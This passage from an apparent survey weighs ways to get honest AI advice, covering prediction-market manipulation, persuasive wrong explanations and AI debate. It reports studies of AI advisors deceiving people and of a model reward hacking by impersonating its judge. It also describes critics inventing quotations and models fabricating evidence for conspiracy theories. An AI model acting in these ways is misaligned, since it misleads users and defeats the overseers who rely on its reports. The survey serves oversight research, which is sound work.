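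Such changes persist partly because traders learn from the price. Someone who would have guessed 50 per cent may see 55 and conclude that others know something. Markets with more traders reversed 33 per cent of the change in a week, compared with 17 per cent in markets with fewer. Markets also reversed more of the change when Metaculus carried the same question and so gave traders another forecast to consult (47 per cent, compared with 23 per cent), though this difference could be due to chance.

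These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. In a follow-up with 110 markets that paid in a currency convertible to dollars, they spent about $16 per market to move prices by 4 points. Prices recovered somewhat faster, but a gap remained on each of the six days with complete data. A hospital's internal market on a single treatment would probably be more like these than like a presidential election market.

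### Traders who change the outcome

A trader can also change the event instead of the market price. In February 2026 Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, launched a contract on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes. Dai, Jia and Yu found in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) that traders were buying the contract and then trading Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds to make their side win.

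After the launch, net orders on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50 per cent in the final ten seconds of each period. The increase was largest when the bet was nearly even, and prices partly reversed within ten seconds, which suggests the orders did not reflect real news. Dai and colleagues then examined the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading. A side that the market gave at least a 90 per cent chance normally lost 1 per cent of the time, but it lost 34 per cent of the time when a late burst of trading ran against it, because people with money on the other side had made a reasonable forecast wrong.

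Over about two months, 821 trading accounts made $8.2 million in these periods, and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. Dai and colleagues identified the accounts by their profits, not by direct evidence of intent, so some may have been lucky.

In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon calculated over the final 60 seconds, which cut the effect of a ten-second push to a sixth of what it had been. The unusual trading largely disappeared. A group of 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after. Any group selected for winning would probably do worse later, but hardly by this much. The fifteen-minute version of the contract had shown little sign of manipulation even under the old rule. People who write forecasting questions can make them harder to tamper with by resolving them on an average instead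 of the value at a single moment.

Some traders know the outcome in advance because they are involved in the event. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market, in April 2026. Prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, an army master sergeant, with using classified information about a military operation to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. Insider trading tends to make the price more accurate, which helps people who consult it without trading. But an insider who can affect the event has a reason to bring about the outcome they bet on. For example, a ward manager who had bet that a new treatment would fail could profit by using it badly.

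### Decision markets

A decision market uses prices to choose between options. The hospital could open one market on whether treatment A will work if adopted and another on treatment B, then adopt the treatment whose market has the higher price. The rejected treatment never gets a result, so the hospital has to void the market on it and return the traders' money, and anyone who made false trades there loses nothing.

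Teschner and colleagues give an example about hiring that carries over to treatments. The price is 60 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B, and a trader believes the right figures are 70 and 80. B is better, but its price is already correct, so the trader can't make money on it. The trader could correct A's price, but if the hospital then adopts B, the market on A is void. The trader therefore profits by raising A's price to 70 and pushing B's below 70. The hospital adopts A, the worse treatment, and the trader expects to make about $2 on A under the scoring rule above. The false trade in B costs nothing because the market on B is void. As with the single advisor, this problem arises even if the trader has no stake in either treatment.

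Randomising the decision restores the incentive to trade honestly. Suppose the hospital adopts the treatment with the higher price 99 per cent of the time and the other treatment 1 per cent of the time. It divides each payment by the probability of the choice it made, so when it adopts the lower-priced treatment, it pays or charges a hundred times as much. Each trade's average payoff is then the same as if both treatments had a result. A trader who pushed B down to 65 per cent would now lose about $5 on average on that trade, more than the gain on A. Correcting A honestly would earn the same $2 without that loss.

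In this example the repair seems to do little harm, because the hospital adopts the worse treatment only once in a hundred decisions. It is much more harmful if one of the options is disastrous, since the hospital must be willing to choose that option occasionally and traders must believe that it will. Lowering the probability makes disaster rarer but the payments larger. At 1 in 100, a trader who moved A from 60 to 70 per cent could lose about $2,900 on a trade that would ordinarily risk $29. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to choosing a bad option at random and may not know the exact probabilities they are using. He shows that with competing forecasters, the decision maker can limit randomisation to options it would be willing to take and still get honest forecasts for all of them.

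Teschner and colleagues tested whether people exploit this weakness. Their participants, recruited online, knew how many of the 100 balls in each of two urns were black, and traded in a market on each urn. A computer then drew a ball from one urn and voided the market on the other. In the first experiment, each person traded alone. When a coin toss chose the urn, the final prices favoured the worse urn in 18.9 per cent of rounds. When the computer always chose the urn with the higher price, the final prices favoured the worse urn in 21.8 per cent of rounds. Manipulation therefore occurred but was rare, although in the rounds where it was profitable, it earned on average about five times as much as honest trading.

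Randomising didn't help in this experiment. When the computer was only more likely to follow the higher price, the prices were about as misleading as when it always followed them, and it picked the worse urn 40.2 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, with two traders in each market, Teschner and colleagues found no significant manipulation and concluded that a rival trader eliminates it. The estimate is too imprecise to support that, since it is compatible with an effect as large as in the first experiment. The participants also earned only about $2.50 each for a short session, and nearly half the applicants had failed a test of the rules. A capable AI forecaster would presumably find the profitable trades most of these people missed.

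## Free-text answers and explanations

The hospital board can learn how likely something is from a probability or a market price, but not why. An advisor that may answer in free text can give its reasons, and the board's pharmacologist can check them for mistakes. But it can also give reasons for a wrong answer, and those reasons may persuade people who would have doubted the answer alone.

### Wrong verdicts with and without reasons

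Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*, measured how much more persuasive an AI's verdict is when it comes with an explanation. They had 1,192 people rate 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a short explanation. About half the verdicts were wrong. GPT-3, now a very old language model, wrote the explanations, and the researchers filtered out the weaker ones.

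The experiment produced 23,840 ratings. Adding up the coefficients in the researchers' regression gives these averages:

| Statements | Correct verdict | Correct verdict with explanation | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False trivia | 2.29 | 2.27 | 3.48 | 3.47 |
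| True trivia | 3.81 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 2.25 |

A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01, compared with a correct verdict. Adding an explanation moved both ratings another 0.25 points in the wrong direction, so most of the damage came from the verdict. People still rated true headlines slightly above false ones after unexplained wrong verdicts, but below them after explained ones. Danry and colleagues quote effects of −1.72 and −0.72 for true headlines, but these are interaction terms, which give the actual change only when added to other coefficients.

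For trivia, a wrong verdict without an explanation moved ratings by 1.19 and 1.38 points, and adding an explanation had no statistically significant further effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have little invested in trivia and don't need reasons to change their minds. If so, removing explanations protects people least on questions where they have no view of their own, which are often the ones they take to an advisor.

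Explaining correct verdicts also helped, widening the gap between people's ratings of true and false headlines by 0.22 points, but explaining wrong verdicts shifted that gap by 0.50 points in the wrong direction. On these figures, explanations improve judgement overall if the AI is right more than about 70 per cent of the time. That threshold works for an advisor whose mistakes are unintentional, but not for one that saves its wrong answers for the decisions it is trying to influence.

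The paper's title also makes a claim about honest explanations, which changed ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points less than deceptive ones did. This may be because people's first ratings were probably closer to the truth than to the opposite, so a wrong explanation could move them further.

The researchers sorted the wrong explanations by logical validity, meaning whether the verdict would follow if the explanation were true. GPT-3 gave an invalid explanation for the false headline that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize. It wrote that he had been honoured for his research on HIV, which doesn't show that the honour was a Nobel. People believed false headlines about 0.2 points less when the wrong explanation was invalid, nearly as much as an explanation added on average. However, there were only 11 false headlines, each with one wrong explanation, and 7 of those explanations were invalid.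 One of the seven supported "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO", which many people would have doubted anyway. Validity made no significant difference for true headlines or trivia.

Participants who called themselves knowledgeable about the subject of a false headline believed the headline slightly less than others did when a wrong verdict came without an explanation. That advantage mostly disappeared when the verdict came with one.

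### A conversation against a single line

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared a live conversation with a one-line answer, using GPT-4.5, a model from 2025. In their third experiment, 420 university students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them. The last of the five was always a question the student had answered correctly, and the advisor always backed the wrong answer. Students were on average 95 per cent sure of their original answer to this question, but 42 per cent switched to the wrong one after a conversation of up to five minutes, compared with 17 per cent after a single line stating it.

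The students' instructions described the single line as a hint from an experimental AI assistant, but called the conversation partner "an advisor". This slight difference may explain part of the gap.

The effect also depended on how well the advisor had answered the four earlier questions and whether students had learned the correct answers to them. The table gives the share of students who switched to the wrong answer.

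| Advisor's earlier record | Conversation | One line |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, and students learned the correct answers | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong, and students learned the correct answers | 21% | 6% |
| Always right, but students got no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong, but students got no feedback | 48% | 16% |

Feedback made about as much difference as the format. Students who chatted with an advisor they knew to be unreliable switched about as often as students who got one line from an advisor of unknown quality. But feedback also made an advisor with a good record more persuasive, and that advisor talked two thirds of students out of an answer they had been almost certain of. Without feedback, students couldn't tell a reliable advisor from one that had been wrong every time. They switched 38 and 48 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance.

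Conversation was even more persuasive when the students were unsure to begin with. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the advisor persuaded unsure students about nine times in ten, regardless of its record. That experiment had no one-line condition, so we can't tell how many would have accepted a bare answer.

Jones and colleagues also asked students why their advisor had so often been wrong. The researchers had told the model to argue for the wrong answers, but even students who had seen the correct answers gave honest error and deliberate deception nearly equal ratings as explanations.

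### What a convincing wrong explanation looks like

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, kept the AI's wrong answers fixed and varied only how it explained them. They gave 205 people 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and a few sentences of explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. The explanations differed in their reasoning (such as an analogy or a step-by-step procedure), evidence, tone and use of visual emphasis.

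Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject. A neutral tone generally did better than flattery or sympathy. The best-performing combination was step-by-step reasoning, citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis, which is roughly how a competent expert writes. But each of the 126 combinations had only about 50 ratings of wrong answers, so much of the ranking is probably due to chance. Formulas and proofs, for example, appear in all ten of the worst combinations and in five of the ten best.

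The result for flattery may not hold in conversation. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success in their chats. This is only a correlation, though, and an advisor may flatter people who are already starting to agree.

On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers less than correct ones (an average of 3.69 against 4.98), but on the hardest questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more than correct ones in business and in biology, medicine and health. In the latter group, which would include the hospital board's questions, wrong answers averaged 5.10 and correct ones 4.76. In mathematics, history and law, people trusted wrong answers at least a point less than correct ones. Fan and colleagues think that people can follow the reasoning in those subjects and notice when it fails, whereas a medical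 claim with a citation is hard to judge without looking it up.

When participants in the study said they had based their rating on the explanation, as they did for roughly two thirds of ratings, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as correct ones, with averages of 4.53 and 4.59. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones. Every answer came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations added to trust. Wrong answers without explanations might have been just as convincing, as they were for trivia in Danry and colleagues' experiment.

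### Reasons that someone can check

Explanations can also help people recognise a bad answer. In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, students were confident of their own answers to the first question they discussed, before the advisor had a track record. When the advisor disagreed, they switched 84 per cent of the time if it was right and 57 per cent if it was wrong. The researchers found no such difference when students saw only a one-line answer, which gave them nothing to compare with what they already knew.

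People can check more if they can read the evidence themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight claims or do more research. Everyone could open two evidence documents with a click. The group that saw no explanation accepted wrong verdicts 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 39.5 per cent in the group where the AI explained its verdict and 32.1 per cent in the group where it explained its uncertainty instead. None of these differences was statistically significant.

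Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that only linked to outside sources, between 10 and 28 per cent of people clicked. But explanations made people less thorough. Of those who got one, 55 to 57 per cent opened all the evidence, compared with 83 per cent of those who didn't. Some participants said the explanations had helped them spot errors in the AI's logic, so reading less of the evidence wasn't always harmful.

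Warren and colleagues studied an AI that made mistakes rather than one that misled deliberately, and it didn't choose the documents to suit its verdict. An advisor that picked its own evidence could include only trials that supported its verdict, so the board would do better to have its pharmacologist search for the trials independently. The researchers also withheld the sources' names, and some participants then took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

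The other main argument for free text is that the advisor can correct a bad question. An honest advisor could mention the interaction with the blood thinner without being asked. It could also point out that the board's question has two meanings and answer both. None of these experiments measures how much this helps, because every question had a clear right answer and left nothing important to add. The experiments therefore probably understate what people lose by allowing only a verdict.

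The advisor's wording also matters. *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight styles of written advice on 98 people, who judged whether 40 claims were true. Participants could ask for advice on each claim, and did so 77 per cent of the time. Their accuracy averaged 56 per cent before advice and 72 per cent after. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points, and plainly stating the key fact also helped. Advice made up only of probing questions didn't improve accuracy, and people spent 18 seconds longer on each claim than when they were given the key fact.

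People most liked a style that mixed the key fact with loosely related detail, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy. All eight styles made them more confident, including those that didn't make them more accurate.

Deliberately absurd advice raised accuracy by 18 points, but the absurd text often contained the answer. For a claim that noble gases are odourless and barely react, the advice called them generous and high-class, but also odourless and unreactive. The result therefore doesn't show that misleading people makes them think harder.

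Sabouri and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and it has serious limits. Each style appeared with only five claims, none of which appeared with another style, so a style may have looked good because its claims were easy to settle. The researchers also wrote the advice by hand, and a language model told to use the same styles might write quite different advice.

### Restricting content instead of length

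A board that wants reasons but fears persuasion could leave the advisor free to write at length and restrict what it may claim. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested a simple version of this. They had 3,996 Americans each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. (This is a form of consultancy, in which one advisor argues for one answer and has no opponent.)

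A standard version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, raised belief in the theory by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. The researchers then repeated the experiment with an added instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for a theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0, and the difference from the earlier 12.9 could be due to chance. With the instruction, the share of the model's claims in favour of the theories that a separate AI system rated false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent.

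The instruction reduced the misleading effect by roughly seven points, in two ways. In 15 per cent of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations, and they account for about three points of the reduction. In the rest, the model argued for the theory, but its arguments were weaker and had about 64 per cent of their earlier effect, which accounts for about four points.

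In Jones and colleagues' experiment, replacing a conversation with one line cut the share of students who accepted a wrong answer from 42 to 17 per cent. That is also a reduction of about 60 per cent, although the experiments measured different things. The accuracy instruction left the model about as good at talking people out of false beliefs as before, whereas a single line removes the reasons for right answers along with those for wrong ones. Jones and colleagues' students were no more likely to accept a correct line than an incorrect one.

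A format is much easier to enforce than an instruction to be accurate, though. A short program can reject everything except "yes" and "no", whether or not the advisor cooperates, and it doesn't need information about which answer is true. An instruction to be accurate works only if the model follows it and can distinguish its accurate claims from its inaccurate ones. GPT-4o had no incentive of its own to promote conspiracy theories, but a strategic advisor could ignore the instruction, or follow it except when it expected nobody to check.

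Developers can train similar restraint into a model. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues told four newer models that they could invent evidence. GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only 21 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Between 41 and 89 per cent of their claims for the theories were false. All four models have since been superseded, but the results show how much advisors of similar ability can differ in restraint.

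The board could also put a checker between itself and the advisor. Fan and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a system that looks up every number and citation in an explanation and marks or blocks those it can't verify. This would stop an advisor from inventing a trial, but not from misleading the board with true statements. Among conversations with the accuracy instruction, arguing for a conspiracy theory still raised belief by 5 points in the quarter with the most accurate claims.

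Free text does make the damage easier to undo. Each session in which the model had promoted a theory ended with another conversation that rebutted its false claims one by one. With the standard GPT-4o, belief then fell by 15 points, to slightly below where it had started. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation and fell to 10 after the correction. If a model answered only with a wrong "yes", a corrector would have no supporting claims to rebut and could only contradict the answer. However, the corrections in these sessions came immediately, and in ordinary life they may come months later or not at all.

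A warning is easier to add than any of these measures and doesn't restrict the format or content of answers. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. A model then tried to change participants' views on a political topic. The warning reduced the model's effect on their views by about 48 per cent. Adding which side the model would take to the warning made no significant difference.

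Warnings may work less well for factual questions. Jones and colleagues told all their students that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically, but many still gave up correct answers. That warning was milder, though, since it didn't mention persuasion. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether warnings make people equally resistant to accurate advice. This matters because a board that gave everything its advisor wrote half as much weight would have much less reason to consult it.

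### From changed beliefs to changed actions

Most of these experiments measured what people believed or trusted, but an advisor can harm the board's patients only if the board acts on its beliefs. Maier and colleagues, whose participants found AI advisors more convincing than human ones, measured an action with real money. People decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. On average, they gave £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice.

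These differences could be chance, but the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of AI advice. With about 420 people making the decision, the result is compatible with AI advice having cut donations by a third or raised them slightly. The researchers also hadn't told the model to persuade anyone. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90, so there was little reason for the two groups to behave differently.

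Costello and colleagues found a similar gap between belief and action. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued for the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour rose by at most 9 percentage points with each of the four newer models. After a model argued against it, that share fell by 24 points on average. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, although nobody in the experiment posted anything.

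Other actions are easier to influence than donations. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the model did change how people invested money. A donation depends mostly on how generous someone is, which a few minutes of conversation may not change. The board's vote depends much more directly on whether it believes the treatment works, so the donation result gives the hospital little reassurance.

The format also changed what the advisor recommended. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it recommended far less, and it affirmed what the user was doing in 87 per cent of chats, compared with 47 per cent for human advisors. There is no correct amount to donate, so neither answer is a mistake. But as another check for flattery, the board could ask for just a number before it discusses the treatment,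 then see whether the advisor's answer moves towards the board's own view.

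## Debate, critique and other structured arguments

In a debate, advisors are free to explain themselves, but each faces an opponent that gains by exposing its mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this format for training AI systems that know more than the people who supervise them. Two advisors each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. A judge decides which advisor gave the most true and useful information, and that advisor wins while the other loses.

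"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AI advisors, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears a single line of argument rather than a full comparison of the two places, so an advisor that loses on one point loses the debate. This makes sense only if strong opponents steer towards the point that decides the question.

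The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting. If it does, an advisor does best by telling the truth, because its opponent could refute a lie. Neither advisor has to lie, since both may give the same answer.

### How a short debate can settle a long argument

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. Alice gives a total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 40 rounds, in which Bob has contributed about 40 bits in total, they reach a single number. The judge only has to do some subtraction and check whether that number is prime.

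Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory. A judge with limited computing power who hears one advisor can settle questions whose answers come with a proof short enough to check, the class called NP. With a debate, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games and which most computer scientists believe is much larger than NP. The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, so in the prime example Bob has to know which half is wrong.

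"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that never saw the whole image. Two debaters claimed different digits, one of them correctly, and took turns revealing pixels. The classifier then chose whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better. Given six random pixels and no debate, it recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won for 88.9 per cent of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent.

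The test was fairly hard on the honest debater, which had to beat all nine possible wrong digits to win an image. But the pixels were always genuine, so the liar could mislead only by choosing which true facts to show. The liar also had to name its digit first. When it didn't, the honest debater's success fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. Much of the benefit therefore came from making the liar commit to one answer. The debaters were search programs from 2018, and the judge was a classifier, which has no opinions for them to exploit. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might side with whatever they already believed.

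### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments with people gave conflicting results on whether debate helps. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a story, but in 2023 another team found that debate did help with questions from the same collection. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) lists the reasons the 2023 team gave for the difference. The 2023 team's judges could question the debaters and continue for as long as they liked. They also couldn't read the story at all, so the debaters knew far more than they did.

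*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Each of the 507 participants chose between a true statement and a false one, saw the AI's arguments and chose again. In a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In a consultancy, one copy argued for one of the statements, whether it was true or false.

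Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with consultancy, though the fall could easily be chance. The two groups started ten points apart. Because the debate group began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, it would have gained about nine points by ignoring the debate and guessing again. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates and 80 judged consultancies. With groups that small, the nine-point gap in final accuracy could also be chance.

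The rest of the experiment strengthens the case for debate. Two other groups read debates before discussing them. Reading the debate raised accuracy from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent in the group that went on to talk with other people, and from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent in the group that talked with AI models. Neither rise was statistically significant by itself, but across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from about 48 to 59 per cent, which is clearly better than guessing. The discussions added almost nothing, whereas counting votes and giving more weight to confident judges raised the accuracy of group decisions from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

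*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges with strong prior beliefs, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued from reference sources, and the judges could ask it questions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. The comparison is easier to trust because initial accuracy was similar in the two formats.

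Debate raised accuracy by seven points among both the mainstream judges and the sceptics. Consultancy raised accuracy by five points among the sceptics and lowered it by more than seven among the mainstream judges. The mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 22.9 per cent of consultancies, compared with 8.6 per cent of debates.

Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Their final answers, treated as forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent.

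### Why assigned answers make consultancy look worse

In both experiments, the researchers told the consultant which answer to defend, and about half the time it was the wrong one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that this can make consultancy artificially weak, because the consultant has to defend answers it wouldn't endorse. In an open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer, so it misleads the judge only when it is mistaken or deliberately deceptive.

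Rahman and colleagues report their results separately for right and wrong consultants, so it is possible to work out how much this matters.

| Format | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| Consultancy, all | 448 | 61% | 60% |
| Consultancy, consultant argued for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultancy, consultant argued for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

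If people responded to an open consultant as they did to one assigned an answer, consultancy would match debate once the consultant was right about 70 per cent of the time. With a consultant that was right 90 per cent of the time, people would be right about 79 per cent of the time, nine percentage points more than with debate. These are rough estimates, because a consultant's honest mistakes might be more or less convincing than wrong answers it was assigned to defend.

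The hospital board's choice therefore depends on what it fears. If its advisor is usually right and makes only honest mistakes, a second advisor arguing the opposite may talk the board out of good advice. But the board may not know how often the advisor is right, and a strategic advisor may save its wrong answers for the decisions it cares about. The results with assigned wrong answers are the best guide to that case, and they suggest a single dishonest advisor can leave people worse informed than before they asked.

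### Weaker models as judges

Developers can't pay people to judge millions of answers, so they often use a weaker AI model as the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps such a judge. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution, and the two then argued their positions. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no evidence that the judge lacked. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

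The table shows how many points debate added to the judge's macro-F1 score. This score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly. The last two columns show how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves, in the transcripts the researchers reviewed.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
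|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. The last two results are indistinguishable from zero. Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

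Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's objection. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was about as good as the judge working alone, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic said without testing it.

Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026), which rewrites an earlier post and adds mathematics problems, describes the pattern more simply: debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability. Five pairings are too few to choose between these explanations.

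Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues left out the later rounds of argument, the judge reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases in the three successful pairings. On the programming problems, a second consultant didn't provide the same benefit as the critic, so the gain wasn't simply a result of using more computing power. The board could apply this with little extra effort by asking a second advisor for one critique of the first advisor's report. It could first test the critic on old questions with known answers, to see whether the critic catches mistakes that the board's staff miss.

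Carro and colleagues also tested AI models as judges, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. A judge that can't tell which of two fluent arguments is better may choose at random, even on questions it would have answered correctly without the debate.

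### Training advisors by debate

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train advisors, which could then answer without a debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge decides how much reward a model gets. Its main weakness is reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rises while its work gets worse.

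Researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether it was correct. Its reward was the share of votes in favour. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which saw the solution and argued that it was wrong before the judge voted. If the solver earned 0.75, the critic earned 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

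At its best, the baseline model solved 72.6 per cent of new problems and the debate model 74.7 per cent. A third model, rewarded using the correct answers, reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and this model. More importantly, the baseline model's accuracy fell as training went on, while the debate model's held steady. If developers couldn't measure accuracy, they wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline.

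The baseline model learned to add comments impersonating the judge to its solutions. It did this in about 90 per cent of cases 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all cases by 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The debate model didn't learn to do this, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

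Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. It later learned to win by raising objections instead, and rarely conceded even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Some of its objections were sound, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

In early trials without a length limit, the critic's objections kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think that without some such restriction, debate training will by default teach models to exploit the judge. However, a critic with only 100 words may not be able to explain a subtle mistake.

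The judge was easier to fool after the researchers weakened it by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. The critic then learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could reply, its accuracy returned almost to its level with the normal judge. But the solver's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations, which debate was not meant to encourage.

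Two further tests address the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In the first, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction whether or not there was a critic, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. This is a mild test because an instruction is easier to unlearn than a goal acquired in training.

In the second, they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whatever it was. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge. So refuting a wrong answer requires both a critic that can tell it is wrong and a judge that can recognise a good refutation.

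Mathematics is a favourable setting for debate training because each problem has one correct answer. A similar experiment by another group, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, also improved the solver's accuracy, but its critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Nobody yet knows whether debate training would work on questions without a single correct answer, such as whether a treatment is worth its side effects.

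### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can also fail when the judge is competent and the opponent is honest. In the prime-counting example, Bob had to know which half of the range Alice had counted wrongly. Sometimes, though, the opponent can tell that an argument contains a mistake but can't find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it came up in experiments as early as 2020.

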